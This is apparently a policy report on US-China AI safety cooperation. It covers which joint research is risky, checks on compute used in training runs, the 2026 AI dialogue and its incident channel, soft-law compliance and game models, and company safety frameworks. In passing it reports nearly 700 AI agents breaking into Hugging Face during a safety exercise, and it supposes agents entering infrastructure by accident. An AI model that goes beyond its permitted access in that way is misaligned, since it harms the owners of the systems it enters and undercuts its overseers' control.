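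A country with no testing agreements can still learn a good deal from open models about what the best models could do roughly half a year ago. This helps with planning, and helps more as the gap between open models and the best ones shrinks. But by then criminals can download the same models, whereas a country with early access has had those months to repair its systems.

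## What the United States and China could research together

Safety research can make an AI system more capable as well as safer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, trains a model to produce the kinds of answers that people rate highly. Developers use it to make models behave better, but it also improves their performance. American officials can therefore reasonably ask whether sharing safety methods with China would also help it build more capable systems.

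Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) considered four kinds of research in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* They reasoned from historical examples and earlier studies, and did not measure what had leaked from past projects. None of the 22 authors lists a Chinese employer, so these are Western estimates of the risks, and Chinese officials may worry about different things.

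### Why rivals have cooperated before

Countries have sometimes helped a rival with safety because an accident on the other side would hurt them too. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, which prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Both countries gained from a lower risk of accidental war, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. Sharing AI safety methods could easily benefit both countries too, but many of these methods could not be explained without revealing how the AI systems work.

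Other projects aimed to reduce suspicion. In the Joint Verification Experiment, American and Soviet scientists worked together on ways to verify nuclear agreements, which helped their governments make progress on arms control. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries let one another fly unarmed surveillance planes over their territory. The planes could carry only certain sensors with a fixed resolution, and the country being observed could inspect them before take-off.

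Rivals also cooperate to share costs, as the United States and Russia did on the International Space Station. ITER, an international fusion power project, is a less encouraging example because it is nine years behind schedule. Bucknall and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate motives for cooperation, so the cases don't show how often such attempts fail.

American and Chinese scientists already do more AI research together than scientists from any other two countries. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the main source of foreign co-authors for Americans, although most American safety papers have no foreign co-author. The two governments have cooperated much less. They held a dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

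### Four risks and four research areas

Bucknall and colleagues looked for four ways in which joint safety research could harm a country that took part:

- It could make AI more capable everywhere, including in dangerous ways.
- It could help a rival catch up or pull ahead.
- It could expose secrets about something other than AI, such as weak points in a country's power grid.
- It could give a rival the chance to do damage, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

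They then rated four research areas against these risks: verification, protocols, infrastructure and evaluations. Verification covers ways to check claims about an AI system or a data centre. Protocols are written procedures, such as safety frameworks and rules for reporting incidents. Infrastructure means the computers and software that researchers use.

| Research area | More capable AI everywhere | Help for a rival | Other secrets exposed | Chance to do damage | Judgement |
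|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Well suited to cooperation |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Well suited to cooperation |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate | More challenging |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate | More challenging |

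No rating is higher than "moderate", and Bucknall and colleagues do not advise governments to avoid infrastructure or evaluations. They left assessing the benefits of each area to later work. A government can't choose projects from the table alone, because a project with moderate risks may still be worth more than a safe one that achieves little.

The ratings also don't show the large differences within each area, so the choice of project probably matters more than the choice of area. Infrastructure, for example, includes both testing software such as Britain's Inspect, which probably reveals nothing sensitive, and a shared computing cluster, which a rival could use to build something dangerous.

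Protocols get the best ratings because writing them mostly means organising common knowledge. The risk is political, since governments and companies have used international standards to favour their own industries. Bucknall and colleagues give examples involving China but consider such misuse the exception.

### A safer project: checking a training run

Suppose the two governments agreed to notify each other before any company trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A Chinese company reports that its latest run stayed below the threshold, and American inspectors want to check.

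A run can use at most C = n × s × t operations, where n is the number of chips, s is each chip's top speed in operations per second, and t is the run's length in seconds. With 10,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations per second, a 90-day run (about 7.8 million seconds) can use at most 7.8 × 10^25 operations, which is under the limit.

A real run would use fewer operations, because chips spend some of their time waiting for data. How close a company gets to top speed depends on engineering it would rather keep secret. But the inspectors don't need to know this, since the run would stay under the limit even if every chip ran at top speed the whole time. They can confirm the company's claim without learning how to train a model more efficiently.

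Scientists from the two countries would study how to determine n and t without relying on the company's word. They might exchange designs for tamper-resistant logs or methods of counting chips. Such exchanges are unlikely to improve anyone's models, so verification gets a "minimal" rating for the first two risks.

Some secrets could still leak. Inspectors inside a data centre would see its hardware and perhaps its security systems, and a check built into the chips could require detailed knowledge of how they work. A country that helped write the checking software could also hide a flaw in it and use the flaw to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest publishing the code and paying outsiders to find such flaws.

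The inspectors would also need some assurance that the company had no second data centre. Spot checks on chip shipments could help, but methods of verifying computing use are at an early stage, and a finished system is unlikely soon.

### A riskier project: testing hacking skills

If an American and a Chinese institute wanted to test together whether a new model could break into a power company's network, they would need to share a simulated network, a method of scoring the model, and the instructions that get the best performance out of it.

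A realistic simulation would resemble the systems that real power companies use, including their weaknesses. The instructions could be valuable too. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its performance on many tasks, and some developers have since built that instruction into their products. Better instructions for drawing out a model's hacking skills would help an attacker as much as a tester.

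Even the scoring system could help a rival, because a team building a hacking model could try many changes and keep the ones that raised the score. If the institutes tested an unreleased model, one side would also need access to a model from the other side's companies.

The US government is very unlikely to allow that. In September 2026 it asked two American companies to delay sharing new models even with Britain, a close ally.

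The institutes could avoid most of these problems by choosing another subject. They could test whether models produce false or biased content, or look for ways to detect when a model has seen the test questions during training. Chinese scientists could also help write better tests in Chinese. Reviewers in Hong Kong or Guangzhou would be well placed to study the problems with Cantonese that the Network found in its multilingual exercise.

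### The September agreement

Official talks restarted in 2026. During President Trump's visit to Beijing in May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the two countries would discuss AI and set up a protocol to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors" (Avcioglu, 2026, *US can hold AI talks with China*). China's foreign ministry confirmed the following week that the two governments would hold a dialogue (South China Morning Post, 2026).

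The two presidents agreed on the details when Xi visited Washington in September. The White House published its version in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published its version in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). The passages on AI are very short, and ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes them side by side.

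| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its "establishment" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Emergencies | A communication channel for SI incidents | A communication channel for AI incidents |

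"Super intelligence" usually means AI far beyond human abilities, but Trump uses it as a new name for AI in general. The White House claimed that both leaders had agreed to use the term, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The Chinese government kept using "AI" in its own text. The difference in wording is mostly a matter of taste, unless someone later argues that the channel covers only superhuman systems.

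The texts agree on the substance, which is limited. The governments promised to exchange views, which commits neither to a research project, and the passages name no institute and set no budget. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the summit as a whole produced no major breakthroughs, although analysts valued the working groups it set up.

Trump had kept expectations low before the summit, writing that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and claiming that China felt the same. Xi, by contrast, spoke of keeping AI "always under human control".

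China says the dialogue has already met once. According to the Commerce Ministry statement in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who lead the trade talks, set up the dialogue and held its first session during negotiations in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* describes the November talks as "inaugural", citing the American administration. The Chinese account is more convincing, because both official texts mention a "next" exchange and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported on talks about AI before the summit began. But the first session probably included few scientists, because it was held during trade talks.

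### What counts as an incident

Neither government's passage on AI defines "incident". Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, wondered whether a stolen model or a market crash would count, and "who sits at each end".

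Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* described different kinds of AI incidents. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent that got into websites or other online systems without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI.

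Governments would report different incidents under these definitions. In July 2026, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. If American agents broke into a Chinese website in the same way but did no damage, the US government would have to report it under Triolo's definition and probably not under Chan's. A broad definition would give earlier warnings, but it would require each government to tell a rival about many of its companies' failures.

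Triolo pointed out that each government would first need a domestic system that makes AI companies report serious incidents. Washington can't warn Beijing about an incident that an American company has kept secret. He also expected the channel to need technical staff, perhaps from existing safety institutes. China's could come from the China AI Safety and Development Association.

Bucknall and colleagues list a shared definition of an AI incident among the protocols that rivals could work on, along with rules on who should receive which information. The United States and China could write this definition without sharing models, chip designs or dangerous test questions. It is probably their easiest useful project, and they will need the definition for the channel they have already agreed to build.

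### Testing practices, chips and Shenzhen

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent went further than the September texts. He said he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned Americans to "harbor no illusions" about their differences with China.

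This was an American expectation, not a joint commitment, and its risks would depend on the details. China can already read general advice in the Network's public guide, but advice on getting the best hacking performance out of a model would be far more sensitive.

Six days after the speech, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. The rules cover overseas data centres where Chinese customers can rent computing power, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, Global Times (2026) reported.

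The new rules still allow officials to define an incident or compare test procedures, but they make joint work on infrastructure harder. For example, Bucknall and colleagues discuss a proposal for a shared international cluster for safety research. Chinese scientists would presumably need remote access to its chips, and the US government was trying to limit such access.

Chip policy also complicates verification. The most advanced American chip that China can buy under licence is Nvidia's H200, and Bessent said there were few orders because Chinese companies were trying to build their own chips. If they succeed, a check built into American chips won't cover Chinese training runs. Engineers would need a second check for Chinese chips, and China might have to reveal how those chips work.

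Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. According to Global Times, Xi called for closer communication on AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. Its account doesn't mention a military agreement, but the next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. Later in the interview he described the agreement as covering the launch of a "major military operation", which is much narrower. Letting an AI system choose targets in a battle already under way would violate the first version but perhaps not the second.

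The reports from Shenzhen mention neither a second session of the AI dialogue nor a definition of "incident". Work on both may have been under way, since the governments had until the end of November to hold the session. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they still had to settle tariff cuts and the future of their tariff truce.

### Talks between scientists

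Scientists can discuss specifics more freely than officials, because nobody takes their words as government policy. The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together leading Chinese and Western researchers, including Yoshua Bengio. Diplomats call such unofficial talks "track II".

Participants at a meeting in Beijing in March 2024 agreed on several red lines for AI, including that no system should help people build weapons of mass destruction, or copy or improve itself without human approval. In Venice that September, they called for international emergency plans, for developers to demonstrate that their systems are safe, and for research on verification. The Singapore Consensus, which scientists from both countries also helped write, covers more research topics.

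Bucknall and colleagues cite the Venice meeting as an example of support for joint work on verification. That support isn't fully independent of their conclusion, because their co-authors include Bengio and two employees of the Safe AI Forum, the nonprofit that organises the dialogues.

Participants in the dialogues can't commit a government or a company to anything. Xi's remarks about human control resemble the Beijing red lines, but Chinese leaders could easily have reached that position without the scientists. Still, experts from both countries have agreed on fairly precise wording in the dialogues, which officials have yet to do in their own talks.

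### Does cooperation help a rival?

Bessent, who runs the talks, has himself made much of the case against sharing. He told a congressional committee that Chinese models "distill" from American ones, which he called "a polite scientific word for steal", according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If Chinese companies do this on a large scale, every joint test that lets them query an American model carries a risk. Bessent also argued that American companies need to keep their lead to defend against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers use.

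He thinks talks are possible because the United States is ahead. In May he doubted that the two countries would be having the same discussions if China had that lead instead. On this view, a project that helped China catch up would also weaken the American bargaining position. According to Asia Times (2026), some Chinese commentators thought Washington wanted talks because it feared losing the race, so each side could tell its own public that the other needed the talks more.

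Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thought September's modest results might be near the most the relationship would allow. China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, which makes both countries cautious. He still thought dialogue could help the two governments understand the risks and build some confidence.

These are good reasons to keep model access, chip designs and hacking methods out of joint research. Joint work on counting chips or reporting accidents would teach China very little about building better models, so the same reasons are weak grounds for refusing it.

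Not cooperating also carries risks. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' preview of the Shenzhen talks, imagined AI agents getting into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure by accident. It is unclear how either government would convince the other that the intrusion was not deliberate. A lead in AI does not protect the United States from that kind of mistake, and might make it worse, because Beijing would have more reason to fear an American attack.

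Both countries also have reason to fear criminals and terrorists, since a group that stole a model in one country could use it in the other. Bessent's list of subjects for the talks includes AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state actors.

Few people expect these shared fears to produce a treaty. Chan, of the Brookings Institution, called arms control for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", although he thought Trump's confidence in the American lead gave the president more room to talk. But Fudan University (2026) described the long-term prospects for cooperation as promising.

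A government that had launched a deliberate attack could use a hotline to call it an accident, and the other government would want evidence before deciding, in the middle of a crisis, whether to believe it. Joint research on verification could help if it produced a trusted way to show which model an agent ran on and what instructions it had received.

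## Why a promise without penalties might be kept

International lawyers call a non-binding written promise between states "soft law" and a treaty "hard law". *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) counts the declarations from all four AI summits as soft law. Governments sometimes keep such promises. The United States never ratified SALT II, a 1979 nuclear weapons agreement with the Soviet Union, and the Reagan administration told Moscow in 1982 that it would not try to. Both countries still followed its limits for several years, each on condition that the other did, as Guzman and Meyer recount in *International Soft Law* (2010).

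### Why governments choose soft law

A state that breaks a treaty can lose its reputation, face retaliation, or find that the other side stops complying too. Guzman and Meyer argue that these costs are lower for soft law, which makes breaches more likely but also less damaging. Retaliation usually hurts both sides, and nobody else gains the reputation that a state loses. Governments that expect some breaches may therefore prefer a softer agreement.

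Governments may also be unsure whether a rule that suits them now will still suit them later. Soft law makes a bad rule easier to abandon, which is an advantage in AI, where a test can become too easy within a year. It is also quicker to negotiate and leaves governments more control.

Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, whose work Guzman and Meyer discuss, also class an agreement as soft if its wording is so loose that many kinds of behaviour would satisfy it. Legal scholars often also ask whether a court or other outside body can interpret the promise. The Bletchley research clause is soft in all these ways. Its vagueness is probably a bigger problem than its lack of penalties, because other governments can't criticise a breach they can't identify.

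A non-binding promise can still be precise, and governments can still monitor whether it is kept. Guzman (2003) treats monitoring, formal treaty status and compulsory dispute settlement as separate tools, each of which makes a breach more damaging to the government that commits it. A government that refuses to sign a treaty might still accept monitoring.

### Compliance and effect

Compliance is behaviour that matches a promise, whatever the reason. The effect of a promise is the change in behaviour it causes. Suppose one institute promises ten joint tests a year and runs ten, but had planned ten anyway. It complied fully, but the promise had no effect. Another promises twenty and runs fifteen, when it would otherwise have run five. It broke its promise, but the promise led to ten extra tests.

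Neither measure shows whether the promise solved the problem. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) reports that members of the international whaling convention kept to their quotas, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high.

*Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) uses a story about school orchestras to explain the difference between compliance and effect. A school board member counts the mistakes at concerts in two districts, one of which has cut rehearsals by 75%. Both orchestras make few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestra that rehearses less may have chosen easier music. In the same way, states may have a good record of compliance because they promise only what they already meant to do.

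The United States and the Soviet Union voluntarily complied with SALT II for years, but this is weaker evidence that a promise alone can restrain countries than it first appears. The treaty's limits closely matched what both countries already planned to build. It did require cuts in missile launchers and bombers, but it let each side increase its total number of nuclear weapons by 50% to 70%.

Downs and colleagues call an agreement "deep" if it requires states to act very differently from how they would have acted without it. They argue that deeper agreements need stronger punishments because states have more to gain by cheating. In their model, two countries would each charge a 100% tariff without a treaty. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% survives if each side answers cheating with two rounds of retaliation, but even the threat of permanent retaliation can't support a cut of more than about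 37%.

### Do states break promises on purpose?

Chayes and Chayes think that states seldom break treaties deliberately. They put most breaches down to unclear terms, lack of capacity, and the time it takes to change an economy or a society. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to protect the ozone layer, only about half of its members had fully reported their use of the chemicals it controls. Most of the others were developing countries that couldn't collect the data without technical help, so punishing them would have achieved little.

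The two lawyers acknowledge that nobody can prove their starting assumption, that states generally tend to comply. Their critics don't deny that accidental breaches happen, but point to cases of clearly deliberate cheating. Between the world wars, for example, several navies exceeded the limits of the Washington Naval Treaty, and Japan often did so secretly.

Both sides cite oil tankers as evidence. From 1954 to 1978, international rules limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, but tankers discharged at least three times the legal amount. Governments then required separate tanks for ballast water, and nearly all owners installed them. Supporters of the Chayes view say owners complied because inspectors could easily check for the tanks. Downs and colleagues reply that ports could also detain a ship without them, and detention cost the operator about $20,000 a day. Because the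 new rule made violations easier to detect and punish, we can't tell from this case which change mattered more.

Both explanations apply to AI research. A new institute that promises to run a test but can't hire anyone who knows how needs help. But when the US government asked two American companies in September 2026 to delay giving models to Britain, nobody lacked the means to share them, so more training for British testers would not have changed that decision.

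### When keeping the promise pays

*International “Standards” and International Governance* (Abbott, 2000) distinguishes standards that coordinate what people do from standards that limit it. Two small games show why a promise to coordinate is much easier to keep than a promise to accept limits.

In the format game, two institutes must each record their test results in format A or B. If they choose the same format, they can compare results and each gains 3. Otherwise, each gets 0. Without an agreement or a reason to prefer either format, they would match about half the time and average 1.5 each.

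Now suppose they agree on format A. An institute that switches to B while the other keeps its word reduces its own payoff from 3 to 0. Neither wants to cheat, so the agreement holds without a penalty. It also doubles the average payoff, so a promise that is easy to keep can still achieve a lot.

The institutes may still disagree about which format to use, and reaching that agreement is harder than keeping it. If Britain's software would give Britain 4 and Singapore 2, and Singapore's would do the reverse, each will argue for its own. But once they have settled on Britain's software, Singapore gets 2 by using it and 0 by refusing.

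### When breaking it pays

In the sharing game, each institute has a sensitive finding, such as a new way to bypass a model's safeguards. Sharing it lowers the institute's payoff by 2, because the finding may leak or a company may stop trusting the institute. The other institute's payoff rises by 3. The table shows one institute's payoff.

| | The other shares | The other withholds |
|---|---|---|
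| It shares | 3 − 2 = 1 | −2 |
| It withholds | 3 | 0 |

If the other institute shares, an institute gets 3 by withholding and 1 by sharing. If the other withholds, it gets 0 by withholding and −2 by sharing. Withholding is better by 2 in both cases, so in a single round both institutes withhold and get 0, although each would have gotten 1 if both had shared.

Repeating the game can change this. Suppose that both institutes promise to share every year, and that each will stop for good if the other ever withholds. Game theorists call this a grim strategy. Let δ, the discount factor, be the value today of a payoff of 1 next year. An institute that always shares can expect

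1 + δ + δ² + … = 1 / (1 − δ).

An institute that withholds gets 3 this year and 0 in every later year. Sharing is at least as good if 1 / (1 − δ) ≥ 3, so δ must be at least 2/3.

The discount factor δ depends on both the interest rate and the chance that the arrangement will end for some outside reason, such as an election. An interest rate of 5% alone gives a δ of about 0.95, which easily meets this condition. If there is also a 30% chance each year that the arrangement will end, δ falls to 0.95 × 0.7, or about 0.665, which is just below 2/3. Institutes that expect politics to end their cooperation soon therefore have little reason to share now.

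The calculation also assumes that each institute notices every breach. Xinyuan Dai, who studies how treaties gather information, points out that reciprocity and reputation both depend on knowing who has complied. Suppose an institute notices a breach with probability q, and a breach that it misses has no consequences. Withholding once gains 2 and puts future sharing, worth δ / (1 − δ), at risk with probability q. Sharing therefore survives only if

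qδ / (1 − δ) ≥ 2.

With a discount factor (δ) of 0.8, the institutes must notice at least half of all breaches. If they notice none, no discount factor below 1 is high enough.

A withheld finding is unusually hard to notice because the other institute may not know it exists. Nuclear inspectors can at least visit a declared site. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses an AI agreement based on a similar idea, in which states would use features built into chips to show that they were following agreed rules. If one state stopped, others would probably stop too. That might work for training runs, but a chip can't show whether an institute has withheld a report.

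Permanent withdrawal is also dangerous if institutes make mistakes. An institute that missed a deadline because two people resigned would look the same as one that held back on purpose, so a single misunderstanding would end the cooperation. A milder threat can be enough to deter cheating. With δ = 0.95, a cheat would lose about 2.7 if cooperation stopped for three years, more than the 2 it gained. It would be sensible to ask for an explanation first, as Chayes and Chayes would advise.

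### Where the five levels fit

Real cooperation often has features of both games, but each level of participation is closer to one of them.

| Level | Closer to | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Published findings | Format game | Publishing ordinary research costs little, and everyone gains from working with the same facts |
| Shared test methods | Format game | Results are more useful when others use the same method |
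| Money, staff and computing power | Sharing game | The giver pays and the receiver gains |
| Access to unreleased models | Sharing game | The holder risks leaks and loses some control |
| A say in priorities and in what follows from results | Sharing game | Those who already decide must give up some of their power |

Promises in the top two rows can last without penalties, which may be why the Network has made the most progress on common test methods. The exceptions are secret test questions and findings that could help an attacker, which belong in the sharing game.

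The sharing game also assumes that both sides have something to give. If a country has no findings, models or money to offer, its partner loses 2 every year and gets nothing back. The partner would do better to stop sharing, however much it values the future. Reciprocity therefore can't bring in the countries with the least unless they have something else that others want, as Kenya did with its knowledge of mobile-money fraud.

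A large group makes punishment harder too. If ten institutes publish a finding, they can't stop a cheating member from reading it. Downs and colleagues suggest that deep agreements may tend to have few members partly because a small group can leave out states that are likely to cheat. They admit that they don't know whether governments must choose between depth and wide membership, a choice that would be a problem for a network that is supposed to be inclusive.

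### Other ways a promise can matter

A government may keep a promise to one partner because others are watching, and a bad reputation would make it harder to reach useful agreements later. Evidence for this has to come from inconvenient promises, since keeping an easy one reveals little. Chayes and Chayes cite a survey by the political scientist Robert Keohane of two hundred years of American foreign relations, which found only forty theoretically interesting cases in which an inconvenient commitment raised a serious question of whether to comply. For AI companies, delaying a launch to keep a commitment would be better evidence than publishing a policy. Partners demanding stricter terms from a company or government that had broken its word would also be evidence.

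People can use a promise to put pressure on their own government. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 was not legally binding, but it included human rights provisions that applied to Eastern Europe. Chayes and Chayes believe that the authority of such agreements helped bring about the revolutions of the 1980s in Eastern Europe and Latin America. Many other things were weakening those governments, so it is hard to say how much the agreements contributed. Simmons's review of research on compliance describes theories that link compliance to a country's type of government. If domestic pressure affects AI policy, campaigners or members of parliament should be quoting the summit promises, and policy should change after they do, with larger changes where critics can speak freely.

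A promise can also lead a government to create an office, whose staff then have a budget, routines and a reason to continue. Chayes and Chayes note that officials normally follow an established rule, and anyone who wants to break it has to persuade them. In the early years of GATT, a trade agreement, many delegates had written the rules themselves and would have been embarrassed to break them. Such personal loyalty may be weak in AI, since Britain and the United States have both changed governments since Bletchley. If an institute kept its funding and mission under leaders who did not make the promise, that would be good evidence that creating an office helps keep a promise, but only if the government would not have founded the institute anyway.

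Finally, a vague promise can be a first step towards law. The 1985 Vienna ozone convention was a treaty, but it required little more than cooperation on research and information, according to each country's means. That is close to what governments promised at Bletchley. In 1987, governments agreed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of certain ozone-destroying chemicals by 2000, and in 1990 they agreed to stop using them entirely by 2000.

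Downs and colleagues doubt that even the protocol had much effect, because most of the cuts came before governments ratified it. But companies may have made cuts because they expected the protocol, which weakens this objection. Governments might also have acted without the earlier convention, because scientists became surer of the danger between 1985 and 1987. To credit a summit promise with a later AI law, one would want evidence that lawmakers relied on the promise in their drafts and debates, and signs that they would otherwise have acted later or done less.

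Soft law doesn't always help in this way. Shaffer and Pollack (2010) argue in *Hard Vs. Soft Law* that hard and soft law often work against each other. A government that dislikes a proposed treaty on AI testing could point to the summit declarations and claim that they already cover the subject.

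## Whether companies kept their summit commitments

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to publish a policy on severe risks before the next summit, in Paris. Unlike the governments' research promise at Bletchley, this one had named signatories, a deadline and a required document, so it is fairly easy to check who kept it, but harder to tell whether it had any effect.

Four major developers agreed at Bletchley to open their models to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given UK AISI that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

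### What the companies promised in Seoul

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments have eight numbered parts under three outcomes. An archived copy is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

- Risk management. Companies assess the severe risks of their frontier models before release and, as appropriate, during training. They set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable and explain what they will do if a model reaches one.
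- Accountability. They assign people and resources to this work and keep their internal rules under review.
- Transparency. They tell the public how they are carrying out the commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal too much commercial information. They share more detail with trusted bodies such as their home governments.

Each company had to publish a safety framework showing how it was meeting its summit commitments. A safety framework is a policy that sets out which severe risks the company tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a threshold.

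The strongest promise is "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if a company can't keep the risks below its thresholds. But the company sets the thresholds itself, with outside advice "as appropriate", and judges whether its safeguards are good enough. Companies can also change their approach to any of the eight parts of the text, including this one, as long as they explain the change publicly.

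### Who published a framework

Eleven companies had published frameworks by about the time of the Paris summit in February 2025, according to METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Ten were among the 16 original signatories, although xAI had published only a draft. The eleventh was Magic, one of four companies that signed later. METR then added Nvidia, which brought the total to 12 of the 20 signatories.

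| Record | Companies | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Had a framework before Seoul | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI | 3 |
| Published between Seoul and Paris | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, xAI (draft) | 8 |
| Published after Paris | Nvidia | 1 |
| Published something narrower | IBM, Samsung | 2 |
| No published framework | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | 6 |

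METR does not count IBM, which summarized its existing practices without a plan for severe risks, or Samsung, whose framework is for AI that runs on devices such as phones.

Nvidia may have had a good reason for being late. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) page shows that officials added the later signatories on 7 February 2025, days before the Paris summit.

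The total has barely changed since. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), none of the three Chinese signatories (01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu) had published a framework by November 2025, and eight of the 20 signatories had not kept the promise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which covers events up to February 2026, names the same six companies as METR. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, and Mistral still had no published framework in June 2026, when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The count for December 2026 is therefore 12 unless one of the six published a framework in the second half of the year.

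Mistral missed a deadline that fell at a summit in its own country, France. It has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, under which companies give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, so European officials may have a framework that the public has not seen. Zhipu's chief executive, Peng Zhang, signed a public statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. No leader of the other eight companies in the index signed it.

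The record looks worse if companies must meet every part of the promise to count as keeping it. In February 2025 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, reported that most of the 16 first signatories had fallen short of this standard, according to the press release *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (Journal of Cyber Policy, 2025). The group named Meta, xAI and Mistral, although Meta and xAI had both published.

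### How much the promise changed

Twelve signatories published a safety framework as they had promised, but some of them would have had one anyway. Companies began publishing such policies in September 2023, eight months before the Seoul summit, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. At the end of the summit, the UK government announced that leading developers would publish frameworks "unless they have already done so".

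Subtracting the three companies that already had a framework leaves nine. Magic probably should not count either, because it published its framework before signing. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) counted four companies with frameworks by September 2024 and another 13 that had promised one in Seoul. That makes 17 companies, but there were only 16 signatories then, so one of the four had not signed, and Magic is the only company on METR's list that fits. This leaves eight companies whose frameworks the promise could have caused. Google DeepMind published only days before Seoul and may have had the summit in mind, so a generous count would include it and reach nine.

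At most eight companies published frameworks because of their commitments, and any of them might have done so for other reasons. Rivals were publishing frameworks, and the EU's AI Act would put duties on developers of general-purpose models from August 2025. Several companies had also already released safety policies for the Bletchley summit, which they could build on.

The timing suggests that the promise had some effect. More than half of the 12 frameworks, so at least seven, appeared in 2025, according to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Only Nvidia's came after METR's list, which dates from about the time of the summit, so at least six companies published in the first few weeks of the year, just before the deadline. But a company that rushed to publish in February might otherwise have published in August, when the EU's rules took effect, in which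 case the promise brought its framework forward by only six months.

Another way to estimate the effect of signing is to compare signatories with companies that never signed. Of the 20 signatories, 12 have published frameworks, while non-signatories DeepSeek and Alibaba have not. This comparison overstates the effect, because a company that already plans to publish has more reason to sign. Among Chinese companies, signing made no visible difference, since none of the three signatories has published a framework either.

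### What the frameworks commit companies to

A company could meet the deadline with a document with very little substance. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, which assesses AI risk management, graded the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria. They took the criteria from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power, weighted them, and scored each company from 0% to 100% on each one. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One or two researchers gave the first scores, and two more checked them for consistency.

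The overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. OpenAI was close behind Anthropic at 33%.

| Area | Median score | Score if a company copied the best practice on every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Finding risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The right-hand column helps distinguish problems nobody has solved from those companies have neglected. Banks already use boards, auditors and risk officers, and some AI companies describe good arrangements for them, so most of the others could do much better by copying those arrangements. Even the best existing practice is weakest in risk analysis, probably because nobody yet knows how to do it well for frontier AI.

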